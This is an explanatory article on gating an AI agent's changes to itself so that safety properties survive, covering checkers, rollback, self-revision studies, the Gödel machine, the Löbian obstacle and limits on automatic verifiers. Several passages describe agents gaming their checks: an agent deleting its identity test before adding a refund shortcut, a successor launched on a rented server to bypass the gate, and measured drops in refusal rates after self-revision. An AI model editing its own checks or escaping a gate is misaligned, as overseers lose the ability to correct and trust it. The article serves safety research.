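# Gating self-updates of AI systems on preservation of safety properties

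## How a gate on an AI system's changes to itself works

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as looking up records, sending messages and moving money. Many agents now also change themselves by rewriting their own instructions, storing lessons from past jobs, writing new tools and editing the code that runs them, and some retrain the underlying model. A gate is a procedure that lets such a change take effect only if there is evidence that certain stated properties, usually safety properties, will still hold afterwards. The idea predates language models. The Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, while the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 tests self-rewritten coding agents on benchmarks.

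Suppose an online shop requires its AI customer-service agent to verify a customer's identity before any refund. After thousands of chats, the agent proposes changing its own workflow to skip this check when a customer gives a valid order number. The change shortens chats and raises ratings, but it also lets anyone who finds an order number on a discarded packing slip collect the refund.

The refund tool will probably not prevent this. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a similar written procedure. Its refund tool pays out even when the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payments interface would, and the customer can receive the same reply whether or not the agent checked. So only a check on the change can catch the shortcut.

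### One round of the loop

A round starts with the incumbent, the version of the system now in force. A proposer, usually the incumbent itself, uses the record of the incumbent's work to generate a candidate, the changed version meant to replace it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the harness, the software and configuration around a fixed model. The incumbent produces a batch of runs, an update step turns them into a possible revision, and if the gate admits nothing, the incumbent stays in force. The paper calls this process "self-evolution" and reserves "self-improvement" for a gain established by comparison.

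The gate then tests a frozen copy of the candidate, away from live customers, because a test result applies only to the version tested. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends sandboxed branches, or shadow execution, where the candidate runs alongside the current version without the candidate's actions taking effect.

A gate cannot always test a change in isolation before it goes live. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate for agents that write behavioural rules for themselves. Where possible, the gate replays up to five recorded sessions with the new rule in force. Where replay is impossible, the rule goes live on trial for three sessions, with no test on cases that used to work. Replay was never possible on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the gate rejected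 no rules there.

The next part of the gate is the checker, which tests the candidate. It can be a proof checker, a statistical test, a test suite or a second model acting as judge, and these differ greatly in strength. *Exo* (2026) describes an architecture in which an agent edits its own running code and a separate guardian decides whether to activate the result. The default check is that the new code builds, and the refund shortcut would pass it.

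What the checker looks at matters too. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct support-desk runs, among them a refund without the eligibility check. A judging model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs for four fault types that leave the reply unchanged. This looks like partial detection, but the model flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The same model, told to inspect every step, caught all of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. (The runs came from a script. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.)

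If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent, and the evidence behind the decision becomes its certificate. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists what the record should link: the generating model, the prompt or memory it used, the code difference, the versions of the data and the evaluator, the test results and the decision. The record should also include rejections, because they show whether a proposer has tried the same shortcut once or fifty times.

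Monitoring continues after an update is accepted because updates interact. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the number of active rules in the agent grew from 13 to 70, and each rule had passed the gate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.017 above an unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks but 0.016 below it in the last. The gate also re-tested the whole rule set on stored cases, but the decline was too small and too spread out for that test to detect.

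When monitoring finds a bad update, the operator can restore an earlier version, which is called rollback. *Exo* can restore the agent's code, stored state and working environment separately, and it keeps the history of what the agent tried. Rollback cannot undo effects outside the computer, so it cannot replace a check before the change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the examples of a crushed object and a damaged gripper; for the shop, the example is money sent to an impostor's account.

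### What can change

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes an agent's state at any moment by four components, A = (Θ, M, T, W). Separately, ψ stands for the settings of the mechanism that proposes changes, selects among them and commits them. These settings include the training procedure.

| Part | Symbol | A change in the refund agent |
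|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Θ | Retraining on chats that earned high ratings |
| Memory and context | M | A stored note that people who quote an order number are genuine |
| Tools and skills | T | A new tool that finds an order and refunds it in one call |
| Workflow | W | The shortcut: no identity step when the order number is valid |
| Update mechanism | ψ | A new rule for choosing which chats to learn from |

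The note and the shortcut have much the same content but different authority. As a workflow step, the shortcut settles a decision that the note might only have influenced, and it does so for every later customer. Chen and colleagues argue that much of the danger lies in this kind of promotion, when something true and harmless in one place gains a power over later actions that nobody granted it. A gate that inspects only the wording of an update will miss this change in authority.

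The survey finds that the evidence is uneven. Researchers have studied how unsafe material gets into an agent's state, how it comes back into use and how to block the resulting action, but they have done much less on repair. None of the twelve groups of evaluations that the survey grades tests rollback directly, and few studies let an agent keep adapting after a repair to see whether the problem returns. Such tests matter because a repair can fail. For one attack in the survey, 80% of the attempts that succeeded through a learned skill still succeeded after the records behind the skill were deleted. The survey also finds little evidence about the gate itself, because most studies begin after an update is in place and hold little information about which candidates were available and why one was chosen.

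### What a gate can require

Let p be the incumbent, q the candidate and J a score, such as average customer rating. A gate can require q to score higher than p, so that J(q) > J(p). It can require q to preserve a property, meaning that every run of q satisfies a specification such as "an identity check precedes any refund". (If the specification is that q does nothing p could not have done, q is called a refinement of p.) Or it can require q to score no more than a margin m below p, so that J(q) ≥ J(p) − m. Statisticians call m a non-inferiority margin.

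The refund shortcut passes a gate on score because it raises ratings. It can also pass a gate that allows a margin of five points. Suppose that two in a hundred refund requests come from impostors and that the incumbent catches them all. With the shortcut, the share of requests the agent handles correctly falls from 100% to 98%, which is within the margin. The shortcut fails only the gate on the property that every refund follows an identity check, and it fails at the first refund made without one.

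*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that a net gain can hide failures on cases the previous version solved, and recommends checking each case for regressions in addition to running the aggregate test. Tayebati and colleagues built a gate that checks individual cases. After replay, it accepts a rule only if the rule improves the target measure by at least 0.05 on a case that had failed and no measure on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more. Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate rejected 1,062. Replay decided 383 of those rejections. In 211 of the 383 (55%), the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that checked only that failure would have accepted it.

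That figure could be too low or too high. The gate replayed at most two protected cases per round, so it must have missed some damage. Agents also behave a little differently each time they run, and nobody repeated the replays, so some of the 211 may be noise. A margin also lets losses accumulate over time if each version may fall a little below the one before, as Wei and colleagues note.

A gate can still use both permission and a score if it decides permission first. Chen and colleagues propose that the gate reject every candidate that lacks the required safety evidence, then rank the rest by usefulness.

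Two words describe how well a gate does its job. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, define them for a gate V that outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject, and that always gives an answer:

- V is sound if, for all p and q, V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if, for all p and q, J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

The terms "sound" and "complete" were defined for improvement, but they apply to any requirement. A sound gate never accepts a candidate that lacks the required property, and a complete gate never rejects one that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Real gates make both kinds of mistake, so engineers measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad candidates the gate accepts, and the true acceptance rate, the share of good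 candidates it accepts.

Soundness is always relative to the specification, which may be too narrow. No gate determines whether the property it checks amounts to safety. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses another retail rule, that a refund must go back to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. In its example, a malicious user presses an agent to send the money to a PayPal account instead, and the agent refuses because of an automatic check on the payment method. The identity rule does not cover this case, so a gate could be sound for "identity before refund" and still admit an update under which the agent verifies the customer and then sends the money to the wrong place.

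### What happens when agents revise themselves for performance

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents and models that revise themselves to get better at their tasks. They examined changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow in turn.

Of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the one on workflows is closest to the refund shortcut. They ran a search method called AFlow for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise a model's work on coding problems, starting from a single step that writes an answer. They kept the version with the best coding score, which generated three independent answers and then combined them. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to this change. But when they gave both versions requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original to 5.6% with the new version, and the attack success rate rose from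 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most dangerous.

Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of fixing software bugs and distilled strategies from its own work into notes. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests was 99.4% without the notes and fell to 54.4% with them. In a simulated service desk, the agent's behaviour was stable until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. An identity-first gate would not have helped, because a verified customer can also make an unreasonable request.

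To test changes to weights, the researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had made up for themselves. Safety scores fell in every model they tested this way. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, and it appeared even though the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a more sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of outside software packages with malicious code hidden in them. Neither result has a measurement from before the agent's revision for comparison, so they show that agents make and adopt unsafe tools, but not that revision made an agent worse.

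Repairs made after the self-updates only partly restored safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training on one self-trained model raised its safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. These partial recoveries are perhaps the study's best argument for checking an update before applying it.

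The study establishes that selecting on a task score can remove a safety behaviour that the score does not measure. Chen and colleagues caution, however, that such harmful cases do not establish how often ordinary self-revision drifts towards unsafe behaviour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the service-desk result rests on ten test queries asked every ten rounds, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Measuring how often this drift occurs would take a stream of benign updates, a fixed set of safety tests and a record of what the system rejected.

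### Why the checker must be out of reach

Suppose the refund agent may edit everything in its code repository, including the tests. In one update, it removes the identity test on the ground that the test fails at random. In the next, it adds the shortcut. The remaining tests pass each time, so the gate accepts both updates. The gate has followed its procedure, but the agent no longer has the safety property.

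The designs therefore all include a protected layer, made up of the checker, its data and its records, which no accepted change can alter. Wei and colleagues let candidates revise an agent's internal critics and provisional checks but never the final assessment. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the agent writes the rules but has no tool that can access the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of promotions. Chen and colleagues would also keep enforcement credentials and recovery records where the agent cannot change them. They do not ask for the controls to be secret, because an agent may need to see which tools it may use and how to escalate a problem, and secrecy alone would not protect the controls.

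A checker that nobody may change will go out of date as the shop adds products and payment methods and faces new kinds of fraud, so somebody will have to revise the tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* allows such revisions but calls for stronger separation than for ordinary updates: approval must stay with an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. Each version of the checker also needs its own label in the record, because a higher score could otherwise just be the result of an easier test.

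Write protection stops a candidate from altering the test, but it does not stop a proposer from learning what the test rewards. Wei and colleagues say that protecting the final assessment does not prevent specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a test but defeats its purpose. Tayebati and colleagues assume an agent that is not trying to get round the gate. Having a second model run the check does not solve the problem either, because a different verifier is not necessarily independent. Two models with similar training may well overlook the same fault.

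## Proof before change: the Gödel machine and trust in a successor

The strictest gate accepts an update only with a mathematical proof that the update is good. A program can check a proof line by line, so a persuasive argument with a gap fails. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system that changes itself only with such a proof. The system is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

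### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs a program, p, with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement for some or all of p, together with a proof that the replacement is worth making. Here p is the incumbent, the replacement is the candidate and the proof is the certificate.

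Every proof starts from axioms stored in p. If the refund agent were a Gödel machine, it would need axioms about:

- its hardware: how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one step to the next;
- its initial program: the text of p as it stood at the start;
- rewards and costs: what a well-rated chat earns, and what each computing step costs;
- its environment: how customers may respond, at least as a range of possible probabilities;
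- its utility function: the goal, written as a formula.

It would also need the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Schmidhuber's usual goal is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

In this formula, s is the complete contents of memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at the current step t, and T is the machine's last step.

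The proof searcher runs small programs that build a proof one line at a time by calling a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and a third records part of the machine's current memory as an observed fact. None of these can add an invalid line, so a finished proof needs no further checking. Another instruction proposes a candidate self-update.

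The search ends when the last line of the proof has the form that Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running p, which keeps searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of anything better that the searcher might find later. A proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, not just that the candidate is better than the incumbent's present behaviour.

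Once it has a target theorem, the machine checks that t₁ has not yet passed, sets a switch, waits for t₁ and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then rewrite everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may replace the proof searcher and the axioms, and it may even replace the utility function if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard. The design protects no software from rewriting, and Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage over earlier designs whose fixed proof searchers could never get faster.

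### What the optimality theorem claims

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", meaning that switching to the candidate has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem assumes consistent axioms and a utility function that can be written as a formula. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains the comparison. A relaxed version replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not lower utility.

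The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof, and "optimal" is relative to the axioms, proof searcher and utility function it was given at the start. Axioms can also be consistent and still be false. Suppose one axiom is that only the buyer ever knows an order number. The machine could then prove that skipping the identity check saves time and does no harm, and it would install the refund shortcut. Even with true axioms, it could install the shortcut if its utility function depended only on customer ratings.

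Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One reason is that the initial search takes too long, because it gives each proof-building program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If a program has 30 instructions, each drawn from a set of ten, and needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the searcher reaches that proof after roughly 10³³ steps, or about 30 quadrillion years at a billion steps per second. A better theorem prover could replace the searcher, since Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any initial searcher, but it would still need the axioms, and nobody knows how to write true and useful axioms about a shop's customers. The target theorem also requires a proof about everything the searcher might otherwise have found, which is much harder than a proof about one candidate.

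Schmidhuber accepts that a real machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory, and that in some environments it could never prove a target theorem. Rice's theorem sets a related limit on what programs can decide about other programs. Later systems with the Gödel machine name, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the statistical Gödel machine, no longer require proof. The latter relies on statistical tests instead.

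Schmidhuber also addresses the worry that a later rewrite could undo the benefits of the first. He says the proof for the first rewrite must already account for all the rewrites that follow from it. This requirement is demanding when the new program will itself act on proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent fails, and named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explained it using a simple agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

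Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which they do not fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action if it supplies a proof, in some mathematical theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

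Now let the proposed action be to install a successor of the same design, which will check proofs in a theory T′. Suppose the agent already knows that the successor's fallback is no worse than its own. It still has to prove, in T, that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's fallback. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor will either take its fallback or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
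2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

T can establish step 1 by analysing the successor's source code, but step 2 is the problem. Here □φ stands for the statement "T proves φ", and T ⊢ φ means that T does prove φ. If the successor uses the same theory (T′ = T), step 2 requires T ⊢ □φ → φ for every statement φ about the successor's actions.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. In words, a theory can prove "if φ is provable here, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. In symbols:

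if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which is only possible if T proves φ.

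For the agent, φ is a statement such as "this action is at least as good as the fallback". If T proved, for every such statement, that the statement is true whenever T proves it, then T would prove all of them, including the false ones. In the shop, T would prove that paying every caller immediately is at least as good as checking identities first, and a gate based on T would accept anything. A consistent theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, therefore cannot supply step 2, so the agent rejects the successor.

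The obstacle therefore affects completeness but not soundness, so the incumbent rejects good successors but does not accept bad ones. It also only prevents the incumbent from approving a successor on general grounds. If the incumbent can work out each of the successor's actions in advance, it can prove that each one is good without step 2. But people usually want a successor because it will find actions that the incumbent could not.

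Simply adding the missing trust as an axiom causes a failure that does not depend on the details of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait until the next step. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent based on ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button.

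### Weaker theories for later generations

The simplest repair makes each successor's theory weaker than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true, as step 2 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can approve no more successors by this argument.

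Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead would allow a million rewrites, but each one, however trivial, would use up a level. The agent could also never use this argument to approve a successor as strong as itself. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this repair satisfactory.

Fallenstein and Soares prefer a result that Fallenstein obtained in 2013. It provides an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can also prove that the next theory's theorems are true, so the agent can go on approving successors indefinitely, but this works only for theorems of the form "for every time ℓ, ψ holds up to ℓ", where a computer can check ψ for any given ℓ. Their example of ψ is that the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ. "No refund ever precedes an identity check" also has this form, if a computer could in principle simulate the shop and its customers. "Somebody eventually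 presses the button" does not. The restriction is therefore milder for safety rules, which mostly forbid things, than for goals in general. Even so, Fallenstein and Soares call the result a partial solution and the problem open.

The obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. But the faster machine would then install whatever it proved to be good, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that the present machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is even consistent. A rewrite avoids this difficulty if it leaves no later reasoning that the present machine would have to trust. For example, in what Schmidhuber calls "uninteresting environments", the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, so it may delete its proof searcher.

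The comparison with not switching raises a stranger difficulty. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. It therefore cannot rule out that, if it stays as it is, it will use a contradiction to "prove" the best possible policy and install it, so it cannot prove that any switch is strictly better than staying. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only the rewrites for which the machine finds a proof. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, the machine will find very few such proofs.

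### Three replies

One reply is to fix the proof system permanently and let only the rest of the agent change. This does not help if the agent must still approve successors by proving that they will do well, because Löb's theorem blocks that proof when the successor uses the same theory. It does work if the checker is outside the agent and stays in force after every update.

Let Safe(q) mean that every refund made by the candidate q follows an identity check, and let the gate accept q only with a proof of Safe(q) in T. People who believe that T proves only true statements can conclude that every version ever in force is safe, because the original version is safe and so is every accepted update. They reason outside T, so T never has to prove anything about its own reliability. T would need such a proof if Safe(q) also required everything that q later installs to be safe. A permanent outside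 gate makes that requirement unnecessary because it tests each later candidate when it arrives.

The weak point is the assumption that every successor passes through the gate. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving AI may eventually want a very different architecture, perhaps one distributed over many computers, with no single entity acting as the agent. A refund agent that writes a second program and starts it on a rented server has created a successor that bypasses the gate. The specification therefore has to forbid this too, which requires a precise definition of a successor.

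Another reply is to demand a proof for each modification, so that nobody has to trust the agent's later judgement in general. Amin takes this approach in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, which concerns programs that can inspect and modify themselves. Such programs have long been hard to analyse formally because the meaning of their code can change while it runs. Amin argues that progress in verification and in language models justifies another attempt at this analysis, and that if every modification carries a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system.

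But requiring a proof for every change does not by itself remove the obstacle, since Fallenstein and Soares's agent already requires one for every departure from its fallback, including every rewrite. Whether the obstacle arises depends on what the proof has to show. Löb's theorem does not prevent a proof that "this new workflow checks identity before it pays", because that is a statement about the workflow's code. The obstacle returns with "this new agent will make only good changes to itself", because that claim depends on the agent's future proofs.

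Requiring a proof for each change also means rejecting safe changes that nobody can prove safe. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a problem, because he thinks humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt unproved changes every day because they passed tests.

The remaining reply is to reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem concerns proof, and an agent can assign a statement a probability of 99% without committing itself to the statement's truth. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some positive results. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self.

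Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses an action for every possible observation in a single calculation. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the two plans have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this proof, because the later self has no decisions left to make. They want results that meet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

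An earlier version, UDT 1.0, comes closer because it decides about one observation at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If p is its probability that the other choice is red, then the expected payoff is 5p dollars for red and 10(1 − p) dollars for green. Whenever p is above two thirds, it chooses red, although green both times would pay twice as much. Such an agent has a reason to modify itself, so any theorem about trust has to exclude such cases by assumption.

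The strongest result that Demski and colleagues prove for UDT 1.0 needs several assumptions. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what they will be. Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and cannot trigger another self-modification. The agent must also value a choice it has not yet worked out at least as highly as it would after working it out. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches" and expect that even the improved versions they hope for will be unrealistic.

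A finished theorem of this kind would still not be enough for a gate. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still do so when it is indifferent. It also has no more reason to give up a bad goal than a good one, so a refund agent built to maximise ratings would have no reason to stop. Using probabilities does not remove every problem of self-reference either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

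### Which gates the obstacle affects

Whether the obstacle arises depends on what the theory T has to prove about the update. The table shows this for four updates to the refund agent, one of them under two specifications. In each case, a gate outside the agent checks proofs in T.

| Update | What T must prove | Does the obstacle arise? |
|---|---|---|
| A reordered workflow | Every refund follows an identity check | No |
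| A new method of proposing updates | The method cannot alter the gate | No |
| A faster proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs in T | No |
| The same faster checker | It accepts only safe updates | Yes |
| A checker for a stronger theory | Whatever the stronger theory proves is true | Yes |

The faster checker appears twice because whether T can approve it depends on the specification. A checker is a program that processes strings of symbols, and T can prove that it accepts only valid proofs. To prove that it accepts only safe updates, T would also have to prove that whatever T proves is true. An operator who already trusts T can accept the proof about validity and infer from that trust that the updates are safe. An agent that must justify its successors entirely by its own proofs can't make that inference. A move to a stronger theory likewise requires somebody outside the system who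 has reasons to believe that theory.

Löb's theorem does not apply to gates that rely on test suites, statistical tests or judging models, because these gates do not accept updates on the basis of provability in a theory. Fallenstein and Soares still expect related problems without formal proofs, since the procrastination argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. For example, a software agent could leave a security fix out of every update because it trusts its next version to either make the fix or have a good reason to wait.

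## What no automatic gate can do

Löb's theorem restricts only a gate that must prove its successor's reasoning trustworthy. Two other limits apply to proof checkers, test suites and judging models. First, no program can judge every other program correctly. Second, a gate with too little information about what makes an update dangerous must either approve bad updates or reject most good ones.

### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

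Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible candidate. In their proof, they give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise, so an improvement is a step from 0 to 1.

Suppose somebody offers a gate V that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete. Four steps lead to a contradiction:

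1. Take an incumbent p that stops and outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate. When q runs, it works out V(p, q), the gate's verdict on q itself. If the verdict is "accept", q outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", q outputs 1.
3. Suppose V accepts q. Then q outputs 0, which is no improvement, so V is not sound.
4. Suppose V rejects q. Then q outputs 1, which is an improvement, so V is not complete.

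Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that there are programs like q that can use their own text in a query about themselves, even though this makes step 2 look circular. By the theorem, for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

In the shop, a candidate workflow could run a copy of the gate on itself at the start of every chat and skip the identity check only if the gate accepts it. Accepting this workflow would let impostors collect refunds, while rejecting it would block a workflow that would have checked everyone's identity.

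The same proof works for any score that depends only on what programs do, provided some program scores higher than another. It also works for a safety property, so no gate can accept exactly the safe candidates. Moser and colleagues wrote their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

It is less clear how much the theorem matters in practice. The shop loses nothing by rejecting this candidate, since nobody wants an agent that behaves well only while it is out of service. But an older theorem shows that such tricks are not the only problem, so rejecting them is not enough.

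### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a workflow file contains the words "verify identity", which is easy to check.

No gate can correctly judge every refund agent against the identity rule. For any computation C, one can write an agent that checks every caller's identity while running C in the background, but pays the next caller without a check if C finishes. This agent is unsafe exactly when C finishes, so a gate that judged all such agents correctly could determine, for every computation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. C need not refer to the gate; it could be a search for a counterexample to an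 unsolved conjecture.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their single-verdict theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate by predicting its verdict, which is a formal version of an agent gaming its test. They also extend the result to gates with easier tasks.

### Search, chance and secrecy

An automatic gate cannot always find an improvement when the proposer offers one, even if it does not have to judge every candidate. Let S be a search program that reads the proposer's code and either returns one of the proposals or reports that it found no improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a proposer that offers a candidate q first and after that only copies of the incumbent. When q runs, it computes which proposal S picks from this proposer, then outputs 0 if S picks q and 1 otherwise. If S picks q, then q is not an improvement.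 If S does not pick q, then S has missed the only improvement on offer.

Randomising the gate does not help either. Suppose a randomised gate always stops, whatever the coin tosses, and accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and everything else with probability at most 1/3. Then there are only finitely many sequences of tosses for each proposed update. A deterministic program could run through them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance and accept when it is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which the main theorem rules out.

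Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists, so the gate isn't both sound and complete. Hiding the code also becomes less effective as the proposer learns from verdicts and reviewers' comments. A gate that stores earlier decisions has the same weakness, because for each state of its memory some candidate defeats it.

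The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because the person's judgement is not part of a program. They therefore do not rule out human review, but they are not evidence that human reviewers judge well.

### What a time limit restores

Real gates run for a limited time, and Moser and colleagues show that a time limit removes the contradiction. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if p stops within T steps and outputs 1. The gate tests at most B proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each, runs each for T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the incumbent. This procedure always finishes, and any candidate it returns raises the bounded score. It finds such a candidate if the proposer generates all B proposals in time and at least one qualifies.

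The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To compute the verdict, it would have to run the gate, which runs candidates for up to T steps, so the candidate would need more than T steps and would score 0.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment, but only with a finite horizon, finitely many actions and observations, exactly computable probabilities and rewards, and a limit on computation at each step. Nobody has a model of a shop's customers that meets these conditions. A simulated shop could meet them, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulation.

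The guarantee also covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose a test has six tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks the agent solves within a time limit, and the true score counts every task it would solve if it had longer. Each new version solves one more task within the limit, gets one more task wrong, and solves the rest too slowly to count toward the bounded score.

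| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2k tasks, the bounded score rises from 0 to k over k updates while the true score falls from 2k to k. Nothing in the chain refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. Something similar could happen to a refund agent if its tests allowed one minute per case but a careful identity check took two.

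Moser and colleagues recommend re-testing periodically with a longer time limit, which would expose this chain because the slow answers would then count. They leave open how quickly the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the re-test schedule.

### Sound gates that miss good updates

The theorems rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. The permanent outside gate from the discussion of Löb's theorem, which requires a proof for every candidate, is therefore still possible. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must fail to approve infinitely many good updates.

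A computer could eventually list everything the gate would ever accept by trying every possible proof in turn. But no computer can list exactly the safe refund agents, because that would also list every background computation C that never finishes, which Turing's result rules out. Since the gate accepts only safe agents, its list must leave some safe agents out. It must leave out infinitely many, because a programmer could add a finite number by hand and complete the list.

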